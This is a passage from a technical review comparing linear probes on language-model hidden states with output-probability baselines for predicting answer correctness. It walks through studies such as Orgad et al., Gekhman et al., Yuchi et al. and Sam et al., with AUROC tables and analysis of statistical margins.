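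Log-probability is a fair baseline for the narrower claim that the usual scoring method understates what these models can do. The verbal method is a better baseline for the claim that hidden states contain something the output lacks, because it prompts the model about truthfulness, as LAT does. LAT's best results beat the verbal method by 26.7, 3.9 and 10.6 points for the three models. This comparison still slightly favours LAT, which used a few labelled examples to choose the layer and the sign, while the verbal method's seven phrases had fixed values.

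The evidence that the models can tell true answers from false ones is stronger than the evidence that they are dishonest. A reading vector built from 50 school science questions also worked on questions about popular misconceptions, so its success can't come from being fitted to the misconceptions in that benchmark. It might still be detecting something that correlates with truth, such as careful wording. To establish dishonesty, researchers would have to let a model answer freely and show that it asserts things its hidden states mark as false.

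### Errors in free-form answers

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets in any format. They labelled each answer as right or wrong and tried to predict the label. Most datasets provided 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples.

Their main finding was that results depend heavily on which token is used. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right, but most earlier probes used the last token of the reply. Orgad and colleagues located the exact answer with string matching or a language model, then tested both hidden states and output scores at that position. The table gives AUROC for the two instruction-tuned models on three datasets. The logit column shows the best of four variants, which take the mean or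 minimum over either the whole reply or the exact answer. The self-assessed confidence column shows the better of two variants.

| Model and dataset | Logit score | Self-assessed confidence | Probe, end of question | Probe, last token | Probe, exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, Math | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
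| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3, Winobias | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3, Math | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The probe outperformed the best logit score in every case when applied at the exact answer. When applied at the last token, it scored lower in two cases, by 0.04 for Mistral on TriviaQA and by 0.07 for Llama 3 on Math. A researcher who compared a last-token probe with the least probable token of the exact answer would have reached the opposite conclusion in those two cases.

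The largest gaps are on Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes in which the model must identify which of two professions a pronoun refers to. Orgad and colleagues note that models often follow the stereotype and fail on sentences that contradict it. A model can be quite confident in a stereotyped answer, so its output probabilities predict these errors poorly. A probe trained on labelled examples can learn that sentences contradicting a stereotype tend to produce errors. Probes at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached 0.82 for Mistral and 0.80 for Llama 3, which fits this explanation. Their success doesn't show that the model has worked out the right answer.

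On TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to predict what kind of error a model would make. They sampled 30 answers to each question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. The probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where at least half the samples gave the same wrong answer. An alternative to output probabilities would be most useful for these repeated errors, because the model assigns them high probability, but the probes did worst at identifying them.

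In another experiment, they used the exact-answer probe to select one of the 30 sampled answers. Selection raised accuracy on all three datasets, sometimes by 30 to 40 points on questions where the model mostly gave a wrong answer or wavered between a right and a wrong one. Some of that gain follows from the grouping. If at least half the samples agree on a wrong answer, majority voting fails by definition, and any other way of choosing can only do better. The baselines were the most likely token at each step, a random sample and a majority vote, so the experiment didn't show whether the probe could beat selection by probability. (When the researchers moved their probes to other datasets, the advantage over logits mostly disappeared.)

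### Ranking every answer to a question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared probes with selection by probability and gave a formal definition of hidden knowledge. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$. The knowledge measured by a scoring method $S$ is the share of pairs that it orders correctly:

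$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

$K$ is almost an AUROC within a single question, except that ties count as zero. A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its internal states has a clearly higher average $K$ than every score computed from its output probabilities.

One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The scores come from Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google:

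| Answer | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalised | Self-assessed confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
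| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, but it scores every answer below 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject both correct answers. $K$ compares answers only within a question, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the probe can separate right answers from wrong ones across questions.

The full experiment used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, and added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where the sample lacked it. Another model labelled each answer as correct or incorrect. In a check against human labels, it identified all the correct answers, whereas exact string matching identified only 19% to 40%.

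For each combination of model and question type, the probe ordered more pairs correctly than any of the three output scores. Its average relative lead over the best output score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. The best output score was always self-assessed confidence. As with the verbal method on TruthfulQA, asking the model to judge an answer was more informative than measuring the probability of generating it.

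The lead was much smaller when the researchers used the scores to select a single answer from the sample. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Selection method | Llama 3 | Mistral | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at each step | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Most frequent answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 |
| Most probable answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
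| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |

Selecting answers with the probe beat selecting them by probability by 1.8, 2.0 and 0.5 points across the three models. Gemma 2, which had the most hidden knowledge by the paper's measure, gained the least. One reason the gains were small is that all 1,000 samples were wrong for 56% of questions, so no scoring method could select a correct answer. The main selection results also leave out self-assessed confidence, the strongest output score in the ranking test.

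When Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of questions, although the model hadn't generated it once in 1,000 attempts. They interpret these as facts that the model knows perfectly but can't produce. But the probe may partly have learned to prefer answers worded like the references, which would favour the added answers because they were references too. Its correct training examples matched the reference wording exactly, while its wrong examples were random samples at a high temperature, a setting that makes unusual output more likely.

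The definition also requires the internal score to beat every possible function of the output probabilities, but the experiment tested only three, none of them fitted to labels. A full-logit probe on the distribution after the answer would count as an output score too, and it can in principle exactly match a linear probe on the final layer's normalised hidden state. If it did in practice, the same facts would count as expressed rather than hidden.

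### Comparing numbers in different notations

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports a wider gap between probe and output in arithmetic. The researchers asked seven open models which of two numbers was larger, one in scientific notation and the other written out, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models were always right when both numbers were in the same notation. The researchers then trained a linear probe on 8,000 labelled pairs to predict the larger number from the hidden state at the end of the question, and tested it on 1,600 new pairs. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the models' written answers, their answers after fine-tuning on the same training data, and the probe on the original model.

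| Model | Written answer | After fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 86.7 | 95.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 84.1 | 97.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 94.4 | 98.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 96.4 | 94.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 87.8 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 96.2 | 98.9 |

The probe predicts which of the two numbers is larger, so it can also be used to predict the model's errors. If the model always names one of the two numbers, we can count its answer as correct when it agrees with the probe and wrong when it doesn't. This prediction is right whenever the probe is right, which was 93.5% to 98.9% of the time on this test.

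Some of the written errors depend more on the order of the two numbers than on their values. With one solved example in the prompt, Llama 2 and Mistral almost always answered with the second number. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in that example, Llama 2 switched to the other position every time. Adding more examples, with the correct answer in alternating positions, improved every model's accuracy, but the small models still performed at about chance when the two numbers were very close.

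This comparison tests the probe against the model's written answers, and output probabilities might have done better. Suppose a model's log-odds of naming the second number are 3 when that number is larger and 1 when it is smaller. The model always names the second number and is right half the time, but its log-odds separate the two cases perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. This position bias makes the written answers uninformative but leaves the information in the probabilities. The comparison doesn't measure how much of the probe's lead would remain against a probability score.

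Fine-tuning the models' output on the same labels closed most of the gap. The average accuracy of written answers rose from 57.3% to 91.6%, compared with 96.4% for the probes on the original models. For Llama 3.1, the fine-tuned answers were more accurate than the probe. But fine-tuning changes the model, so these results don't show that the original output already contained the information. Adding the probe's error to the training objective raised the average accuracy of written answers to 94.8%, which suggests that better internal representations can lead to better answers.

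Model size may also matter. GPT-4.1, a much larger closed model, wrote the correct answer 94.2% of the time with the same example in the prompt. The researchers had no access to its hidden states, so they couldn't test whether a probe would do even better.

### Correctness before the answer

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicts correctness before a model has given its answer. It studies Ouro, a looped model that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times, and reports an AUROC of 0.758 for a probe on the hidden states of the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the reply. An automatic detector selected 412 test replies that hadn't yet stated an answer, but it missed one answer format, so 15 of them did contain an answer. Only 45 of the 412 replies were wrong, which gives the AUROC an uncertainty of about ±0.07 by a standard approximation.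 A fine-tuned language model predicted correctness better than the probe.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether a model's first attempt at each of 444 LiveCodeBench programming tasks will pass the task's tests. Harder problems may have longer descriptions, so a probe could succeed by measuring length. To control for this, the paper also fits the probe after removing the part of each hidden-state entry that prompt length predicts linearly. The same check would be useful for Winobias, where a probe may be detecting the type of sentence. Even after such a check, a successful probe shows only that hidden states carry a signal, and it must still be compared with output probabilities to show that it predicts better.

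*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) added a sentence's log-probability to a hidden-state probe that predicts whether the sentence is grammatical, and found little improvement. A linear model could also recover much of the length-normalised log-probability from the hidden states alone. In this task, the hidden states already contained most of the useful information in the log-probability, although grammaticality is a property of a text rather than of the model's behaviour.

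### What the successful cases have in common

In most of these cases, something other than truth drives the model's output: the popularity of a false belief on TruthfulQA, a stereotype on Winobias, a better-known engine with the same name in the Volvo example, and the position of an answer in the prompt in the numbers study. A high probability is then weak evidence that the answer is right. The hidden state can carry both the misleading influence and information about the correct answer, and a probe can learn to use only that information.

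The comparisons also give the two sides different amounts of help:

| Study | Output-based rival | Labels for the rival | Labels for the hidden-state method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, TruthfulQA | Log-probability, verbal method | None | 5 to 25 examples, for sign and layer |
| Orgad and colleagues | Logit scores, self-assessed confidence | None | Up to 10,000 answers |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Answer probability, self-assessed confidence | None | 2,000 questions with two answers each |
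| Yuchi and colleagues | Written answer | One example in the prompt | 8,000 pairs |

LAT used so few labels that they can't explain much of its success on TruthfulQA. The other probes had thousands of labelled examples from the same kind of question as the test set, and a classifier can learn from these which names, sentence types or topics go with errors. Some of that information may be available in the output too. In Fedzechkina and colleagues' image study, a linear probe on a few hundred logits nearly matched one on the best hidden state for several properties. None of the comparisons in the table includes a classifier trained on the original model's output with the same labels as the hidden-state probe. Sam and colleagues trained one on the output from their follow-up questions, and the hidden-state probe often no longer did better.

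## Cases where hidden states only match or fall below logits and log-probabilities

In *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box LLMs through Self-Queries*, a version of their follow-up-question paper under another title, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) trained a hidden-state probe and output-based classifiers on the same labels. The probe beat a classifier trained on the full next-token distribution in 15 of 21 comparisons, lost in five and tied in one, but most of the differences are too small to tell from chance. On questions with free-form answers, asking the model whether its answer was correct predicted errors better than the probe every time.

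### The probes and the datasets

The experiments tested Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on seven datasets. Natural Questions (factual questions) and SQuAD require free-form answers. The other five have fixed options: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), CommonsenseQA (five options), WinoGrande (two options), HaluEval (spotting hallucinated answers) and DHate (spotting hateful comments). The classifiers predicted whether the model's answer to each question was right.

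The researchers used the first 5,000 training examples of each dataset (3,500 for HaluEval, and 1,000 for the largest model) and the first 1,000 test examples. The hidden-state baseline, which the paper calls "RepE", is a last-token probe. The paper doesn't specify the layer, or whether the text before the last token includes the model's answer.

The table gives the AUROC of the last-token probe ("hidden") and the full-logit probe ("logits"):

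| Dataset | 3B hidden | 3B logits | 8B hidden | 8B logits | 70B hidden | 70B logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.664 | 0.593 | 0.652 | 0.563 | 0.712 | 0.666 |
| SQuAD | 0.703 | 0.689 | 0.699 | 0.684 | 0.707 | 0.698 |
| BoolQ | 0.703 | 0.699 | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.836 | 0.842 | 0.891 | 0.888 | 0.948 | 0.942 |
| WinoGrande | 0.541 | 0.540 | 0.593 | 0.596 | 0.551 | 0.546 |
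| HaluEval | 0.667 | 0.675 | 0.605 | 0.619 | 0.597 | 0.603 |
| DHate | 0.961 | 0.936 | 0.978 | 0.973 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The hidden states have a median advantage of 0.005. Their mean advantage is 0.013, but only 0.004 without Natural Questions.

Near-ties would be expected if the hidden state came from the final layer, because unregularised linear probes on the normalised final state and on the logits can produce the same scores. But a middle layer might happen to do equally well, so near-ties don't prove that the final layer was used. Either way, the experiment tested only one untuned probe per model and dataset, and a search over layers and token positions, like the one by Orgad and colleagues, might have found a better one.

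### How large a difference could be chance

The table has no error bars, but the size of the test set allows a rough estimate. For an AUROC of $A$, with $n_+$ right answers and $n_-$ wrong ones, the Hanley–McNeil approximation gives the standard error as

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+\,n_-}$$

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

With 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of 0.016, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.03.

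Two probes tested on the same questions share some of this error, because an unusually easy set of questions raises both scores. If $r$ is the correlation between their errors and both have about the same standard error, the standard error of the difference is $\mathrm{SE}\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. At an AUROC of 0.70, this gives:

| Correlation $r$ | 95% margin for the difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.046 |
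| 0.5 | ±0.032 |
| 0.8 | ±0.020 |
| 0.9 | ±0.014 |

At a correlation of 0.5, four of the 21 differences exceed their margins, and all four favour the hidden states. Three are the Natural Questions results (0.071, 0.090 and 0.046). The fourth is the 0.025 difference for the smallest model on DHate, where the margin is only about ±0.014 because standard errors shrink as AUROC approaches 1. The hidden states' largest loss, 0.013 on HaluEval, would exceed its margin only if the correlation were above about 0.93. The hidden-state probe lost at all three model sizes on HaluEval, but these losses are weak evidence that logits work better there.

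The margins grow when one class is small. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers were right, or only 100 were wrong, the standard error at 0.70 would be 0.024 to 0.030. At a correlation of 0.5, the margin would be about ±0.05 to ±0.06, and the 70-billion-parameter model's result on Natural Questions would no longer be clear.

The 21 results are not independent because the three models answered the same test questions. This weakens the evidence from the hidden states' 15 wins and five losses, which may suggest a small but consistent advantage. Averaged over the models, the hidden states lead on six of the seven datasets. If each method were equally likely to lead on any dataset, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur one time in eight.

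These margins also leave out variation from the choice of training examples, which affects fitted probes but not untrained scores. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) measures this variation by fitting each probe on five selections of training questions and reporting the mean and standard deviation of its accuracy. The paper's log-probability baseline has no fitted parameters, so it has a single accuracy on the 1,165 test questions from ARC-Challenge. That accuracy still has a standard error of up to 1.5 percentage points from the choice of test questions.

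### The advantage on Natural Questions

The clearest advantage for hidden states depends on the type of classifier. Sam and colleagues repeated the comparison for the two larger models with small neural networks, which had five layers and only eight units in each hidden layer. On Natural Questions with the 8-billion-parameter model, the order reversed:

| Classifier | 8B hidden | 8B logits | 70B hidden | 70B logits |
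|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.652 | 0.563 | 0.712 | 0.666 |
| Neural network | 0.592 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.731 |

For both models, a classifier on logits had the highest score in the table, so the full distribution contained useful information that the linear probe missed. This may be partly because the researchers used the default ridge penalty for every linear classifier, especially if the inputs were probabilities rather than logits.

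The 0.500 for the largest model is almost certainly a training failure. A classifier that gives every example the same score gets exactly 0.5, as did eight of the 28 networks trained on hidden states or full logits. One of the eight used the 70-billion-parameter model's hidden states on CommonsenseQA, from which a linear probe had reached 0.948. In the seven pairs where neither network failed, hidden states scored higher four times and logits three times. With so many failures, these results can't establish which input is better in general, but they make the linear result on Natural Questions less convincing.

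### Single scores for free-form answers

Predictors that consist of one number did much better than either probe on some of the free-form questions. The table compares the last-token probe with the model's self-assessed confidence before and after answering, the log-probability of its answer, and QueRE, the method that trains a classifier on the replies to about 50 follow-up questions:

| Dataset and model | Last-token probe | Confidence before answering | Confidence after answering | Answer log-probability | QueRE |
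|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 3B | 0.664 | 0.527 | 0.819 | 0.907 | 0.960 |
| Natural Questions, 8B | 0.652 | 0.515 | 0.850 | 0.792 | 0.948 |
| Natural Questions, 70B | 0.712 | 0.556 | 0.798 | 0.833 | 0.953 |
| SQuAD, 3B | 0.703 | 0.508 | 0.922 | 0.686 | 0.958 |
| SQuAD, 8B | 0.699 | 0.515 | 0.793 | 0.606 | 0.949 |
| SQuAD, 70B | 0.707 | 0.510 | 0.782 | 0.753 | 0.894 |

Confidence after answering beat the last-token probe in all six rows, by 0.075 to 0.219, and even the smallest gap is well beyond the margin for balanced classes. The log-probability of the answer beat the probe in four rows and did worse in two. QueRE beat the probe in all six, by 0.19 to 0.30.

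The confidence the model gave before answering was barely better than chance, and the last-token probe beat it by at least 0.14. The timing of the prediction therefore matters a lot. If the probe's hidden state came from the end of the question, the probe had to predict whether the answer would be right before the answer existed, while the three predictors on the right of the table all use the answer.

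Earlier evidence suggests that this could explain part of the gap. In Orgad and colleagues' experiments on TriviaQA, probes did better on hidden states from the exact answer than on those from the end of the question. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that Cencerrado and colleagues also probed hidden states just after the question and predicted correctness better than chance on trivia questions, but found mathematical reasoning harder.

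If the hidden state did come after the answer, the result would count more heavily against last-token probes. It would mean that the model's assessment of its answer is easy to get by asking but hard to find with a linear probe at the last token. Repeating the experiment with hidden states from both positions would distinguish the two explanations, as would probing the hidden state at the end of "Do you think your answer is correct?", where the model computes its probability of "yes".

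QueRE's features also include both confidence scores and the log-probability of the answer, so only part of its lead comes from the follow-up questions. For the smallest model on SQuAD, confidence after answering scored 0.922 on its own, and the full set of features scored 0.958. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the increase was much larger, from 0.793 to 0.949.

### Fixed options reverse the result

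On the five datasets with fixed options, the last-token probe beat the confidence score after answering in all 15 comparisons. The table gives averages over the three Llama models. The semantic score measures uncertainty after grouping tokens that express the same option.

| Dataset | Last-token probe | Confidence after answering | Option probabilities | Semantic score | QueRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
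| BoolQ | 0.785 | 0.699 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.814 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.892 | 0.574 | 0.585 | 0.822 | 0.841 |
| WinoGrande | 0.562 | 0.523 | 0.506 | 0.515 | 0.538 |
| HaluEval | 0.623 | 0.532 | 0.639 | 0.524 | 0.676 |
| DHate | 0.980 | 0.544 | 0.392 | 0.540 | 0.815 |

The option probabilities outperformed the hidden-state probe only on HaluEval, with AUROCs of 0.751 against 0.667 for the smallest model and 0.634 against 0.605 for the 8-billion-parameter one, though the second lead is within the margin of error. For the largest model, the probe did better, at 0.597 against 0.532. On HaluEval, the researchers also asked the two smaller models for numerical confidence scores, either for their three best answers or after step-by-step reasoning. These scores had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.50, worse than either the probe or the option probabilities.

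On CommonsenseQA, the option probabilities scored about 0.3 less than the hidden states. But a linear classifier may be a poor way to use them. Suppose a question has two options and the model gives them normalised probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. A linear classifier then computes

$$w_1 p + w_2(1-p) + b = (w_1-w_2)\,p + (w_2+b)$$

This score either always rises or always falls as $p$ increases, so it ranks questions by how strongly the model favours the first option rather than by how confident the model is. The larger of $p$ and $1-p$ would measure confidence directly. A linear classifier has the same problem with five options in a fixed order, because it can't compute which probability is the largest.

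The results with neural networks fit this explanation on some datasets. For the 8-billion-parameter model, replacing the linear classifier on the option probabilities with a network raised the score from 0.686 to 0.836 on BoolQ and from 0.378 to 0.747 on DHate. The BoolQ score beats both classifiers on the hidden states (0.786 for the linear one and 0.811 for the network). For the largest model, the network on option probabilities scored 0.822 on BoolQ, still lower than with the hidden states.

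The network gave no improvement on CommonsenseQA. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it and the linear classifier both scored 0.586, matching to four decimal places. This would be normal if the input were a single number, but it is surprising if the network had five probabilities to combine. The semantic score, which also uses only the output, averaged 0.822 on this dataset. It was 0.04 to 0.11 below the hidden-state probe, so much of the probe's apparent advantage over option probabilities disappears with a better output-based score.

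The full logits scored about as well as the hidden states on CommonsenseQA, so the output contained the information that the option probabilities lacked. Full logits include the identities of other likely tokens. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) points out that two decoding states can have the same ranked probabilities but different candidate tokens, so a detector that uses only the ranked probabilities can't distinguish them. The paper's detector combines each probability with a code for its token, and including the identities consistently improved its predictions. Fixed random codes worked at least as well as pretrained token embeddings, so the detector didn't need prior information about which tokens have similar meanings.

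QueRE also lost much of its advantage when the answer options were fixed, beating the last-token probe in only six of 15 comparisons. It won all three on HaluEval, but lost all three on WinoGrande and all three on DHate. Over all seven datasets, it won 12 of 21 comparisons with the hidden states and 12 of 21 with the full logits. So Sam and colleagues are right that follow-up questions often outperform predictors with full access to the model, but the large gains are all on free-form answers.

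### Testing on a different dataset

A probe is more useful if it works on questions unlike those in its training data. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers trained classifiers on SQuAD and tested them on Natural Questions, then did the reverse. The table also shows the scores of classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset:

| Trained on | Tested on | Last-token probe | Full logits | Confidence after answering | Answer log-probability | QueRE |
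|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.798 | 0.833 | 0.953 |
| SQuAD | Natural Questions | 0.490 | 0.572 | 0.798 | 0.833 | 0.896 |
| SQuAD | SQuAD | 0.707 | 0.698 | 0.782 | 0.753 | 0.894 |
| Natural Questions | SQuAD | 0.497 | 0.528 | 0.782 | 0.753 | 0.793 |

The last-token probe fell to chance in both directions. The full-logit probe stayed clearly above chance only when trained on SQuAD. The single scores didn't change at all, for a simple mathematical reason. A logistic regression on one score $s$ gives

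$$P(\text{correct}\mid s) = \sigma(ws+b)$$

If $w$ is positive, the predictions rank the questions in the same order as $s$, so the AUROC doesn't depend on the exact values of $w$ and $b$. A negative $w$ reverses the order. Training on the wrong dataset can therefore lower a single score's AUROC only by giving $w$ the wrong sign or making it exactly zero. The researcher fixes the sign of an untrained score in advance, so training can't change it. The predicted probabilities may still be badly calibrated on the new dataset, because they depend on $w$ and $b$.

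A single score can predict correctness poorly on a new dataset. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the log-probability of the answer scored 0.792 on Natural Questions but 0.606 on SQuAD. The difference comes from how log-probability relates to correctness on each dataset, and more training data would not change it.

A last-token probe on the largest model has 8,192 weights, so training can make it rank the questions in many different ways. SQuAD questions come with a passage to read, while two solved examples precede each Natural Questions prompt. These differences may shift the hidden states, but a uniform shift can't explain the collapse, because adding the same vector $\Delta$ to every hidden state changes every score by $w\cdot\Delta$ and leaves the AUROC unchanged. The learned direction itself therefore doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones on the other dataset.

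Hidden states may still contain a general signal of correctness despite this result. Training on only 1,000 examples from one dataset did little to favour such a signal over features peculiar to that dataset. Training on several datasets at once might reduce the probe's reliance on those features. Orgad and colleagues' probes also lost most of their advantage over logit scores when tested on datasets they weren't trained on, so the problem isn't limited to this paper's set-up.

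QueRE kept more of its accuracy on a new dataset than the other trained classifiers did, but its lead over simpler scores shrank. When trained on Natural Questions and tested on SQuAD, it scored 0.793, which is 0.012 higher than the score from the single question about confidence. That difference is within the margin of error, so the roughly 50 extra questions added little on SQuAD.

The researchers also used SQuAD to test transfer between model sizes. They couldn't test the last-token probe, because models of different sizes have hidden states of different lengths. The full-logit probes could be transferred because the models share a vocabulary, but they scored only 0.548 and 0.488, while QueRE scored 0.841 and 0.830.

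### Reasons to doubt some of the scores

The perfect AUROC on DHate is hard to believe. It means that some cut-off separates all the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Since DHate has only two possible answers, reversing the wrong ones would classify all 1,000 comments correctly. In the same paper, GPT-3.5 classified 77% of DHate comments correctly.

Perfect scores would be less surprising if the model had made only a handful of errors, but the paper's accuracy guarantees suggest otherwise. For a probe with weights $w$ fitted on $n$ examples, the guarantee has the form

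$$\text{error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2/4\sigma^2 + \log(n/\delta) + 10}{n-1}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is a variance the researchers choose and $\delta$ is 0.01. For the largest model's hidden states on DHate, they report a guaranteed accuracy of 78.4%. Even with no training errors and weights of zero, this formula can't give such a high figure with fewer than about 444 examples. The researchers balanced the two classes for this calculation. If they did so by discarding examples from the larger class, at least 222 of the original 1,000 training answers were right and at least 222 were wrong. Errors would then be common, and a flaw in the labels or in the selection of comments would be a more likely explanation than a perfect probe. If they balanced the classes by repeating examples, the calculation shows nothing about how many errors there were.

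The guarantees don't show which input is better. Logits have the higher guarantee on SQuAD and BoolQ for both models tested, although hidden states have the higher AUROC in all four cases. On Natural Questions, hidden states have both the higher guarantee and the higher AUROC. Several guarantees for the probes are below 50%, which random guessing would achieve on balanced classes. For example, the guarantee for the largest model on SQuAD is 45.0% with hidden states and 50.0% with logits.

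The DHate scores for option probabilities are also strange, ranging from 0.365 to 0.432, well below the chance level of 0.5. Logistic regression fits the sign of its weights to the training data, so test scores consistently this far below chance suggest that the training and test examples differ or that the researchers didn't fit this baseline to the labels. The researchers took the first examples from each dataset, so the training and test examples could differ if the file was ordered.

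QueRE's very high scores on free-form answers also didn't extend to OpenAI's models:

| Dataset and model | Top-5 logits | Confidence after answering | Answer log-probability | QueRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | 0.570 | 0.603 | 0.509 | 0.671 |
| Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 0.546 | 0.606 | 0.503 | 0.665 |
| SQuAD, GPT-3.5 | 0.560 | 0.582 | 0.499 | 0.669 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o-mini | 0.647 | 0.508 | 0.575 | 0.709 |

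QueRE still had the best score in each row, but its scores were about 0.2 to 0.3 lower than for the Llama models. A smaller training set can't explain the difference, because the researchers used 1,000 training examples for both the GPT models and the largest Llama model. Hidden states are unavailable for the GPT models, so the table can't show whether a probe would have done better. On the fixed-option datasets, the top five logits beat QueRE in five of ten comparisons on the GPT models, so the follow-up questions had no general advantage there either.

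One possible explanation is that the predictors for the Llama models partly detected the form of an answer. SQuAD answers counted as correct only if they matched the reference exactly, so a model that wrote a full sentence instead of a name could be marked wrong. On Natural Questions, the researchers added the solved examples to help the models match the expected format. If many of the Llama models' recorded errors were formatting errors, any predictor that depends on the finished answer could have detected them, while a probe at the end of the question would have had to predict the answer's phrasing in advance. An easy test would be to use answer length as a baseline.

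### Other baselines from 2025 and 2026

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* does include a length baseline. Its probe at the end of the prompt predicted whether a program would pass its tests with an average AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits of the data, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. This is good evidence that a last-token probe can work before the model writes an answer, and the score is higher than the 0.65 to 0.71 on free-form questions. But the result doesn't contradict the near-ties in the Llama experiments, because prompt length is a much weaker baseline than the full next-token distribution.

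In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, hidden states did beat log-probabilities. After the first 48 tokens of a reply, their mean and minimum log-probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.530. Adding the hidden states raised this to 0.683, and the hidden states alone did equally well. The 95% interval for the increase is 0.047 to 0.259, so the advantage appears real but could be small.

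Another baseline in the same study included facts about the question, such as prompt length and the number of rules in the problem. It predicted about as well as the hidden states across different questions, so much of what the probe detected may have been the difficulty of the question. Difficulty can't explain everything, because a signal remained in comparisons between two answers to the same question. The log-probability of the first 48 tokens is also a poor substitute for the log-probability of an answer the model hasn't yet given.

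*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) uses a more complete set of baselines. Its task is to classify how a piece of diagnostic evidence bears on a causal question, so the label concerns the text rather than the model's behaviour. The study compares a probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5 with the model's highest-scoring answer and with a linear classifier of the same type on the logits of the four answer options. It fits both the probe and the option-logit classifier on the development set, which removes the difference in supervision found in most comparisons that favour hidden states. It also trains linear classifiers on the text alone, using word and character frequencies or the representations of two separate language models. If one of these matched the hidden-state probe, the prediction would not depend on anything specific to Qwen2.5. Text-only classifiers would also be useful baselines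 for predicting correctness, because a classifier can often learn which kinds of question a model gets wrong without access to that model.

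## Fitting the direction: principal components against simpler linear probes

In most tests that fit directions to the same hidden states in several ways, difference-in-means predicts at least as well as principal component analysis (PCA), the method behind LAT reading vectors. The gap is large on ordinary text and small on prompts that ask about truth. Using the same hidden states isolates the effect of the fitting method, whereas comparisons between hidden states and outputs often also change the prompt, the token and the number of labels.

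### What each method optimises

Every method here produces a direction $w$, but they differ in what they count as a good one.

| Method | Direction it chooses | Use of labels | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | Greatest variation among differences between paired hidden states | Sign and layer only | Another feature varies more than the concept |
| Difference-in-means | From the average negative example to the average positive one | Yes | Features overlap in ways the averages don't reveal |
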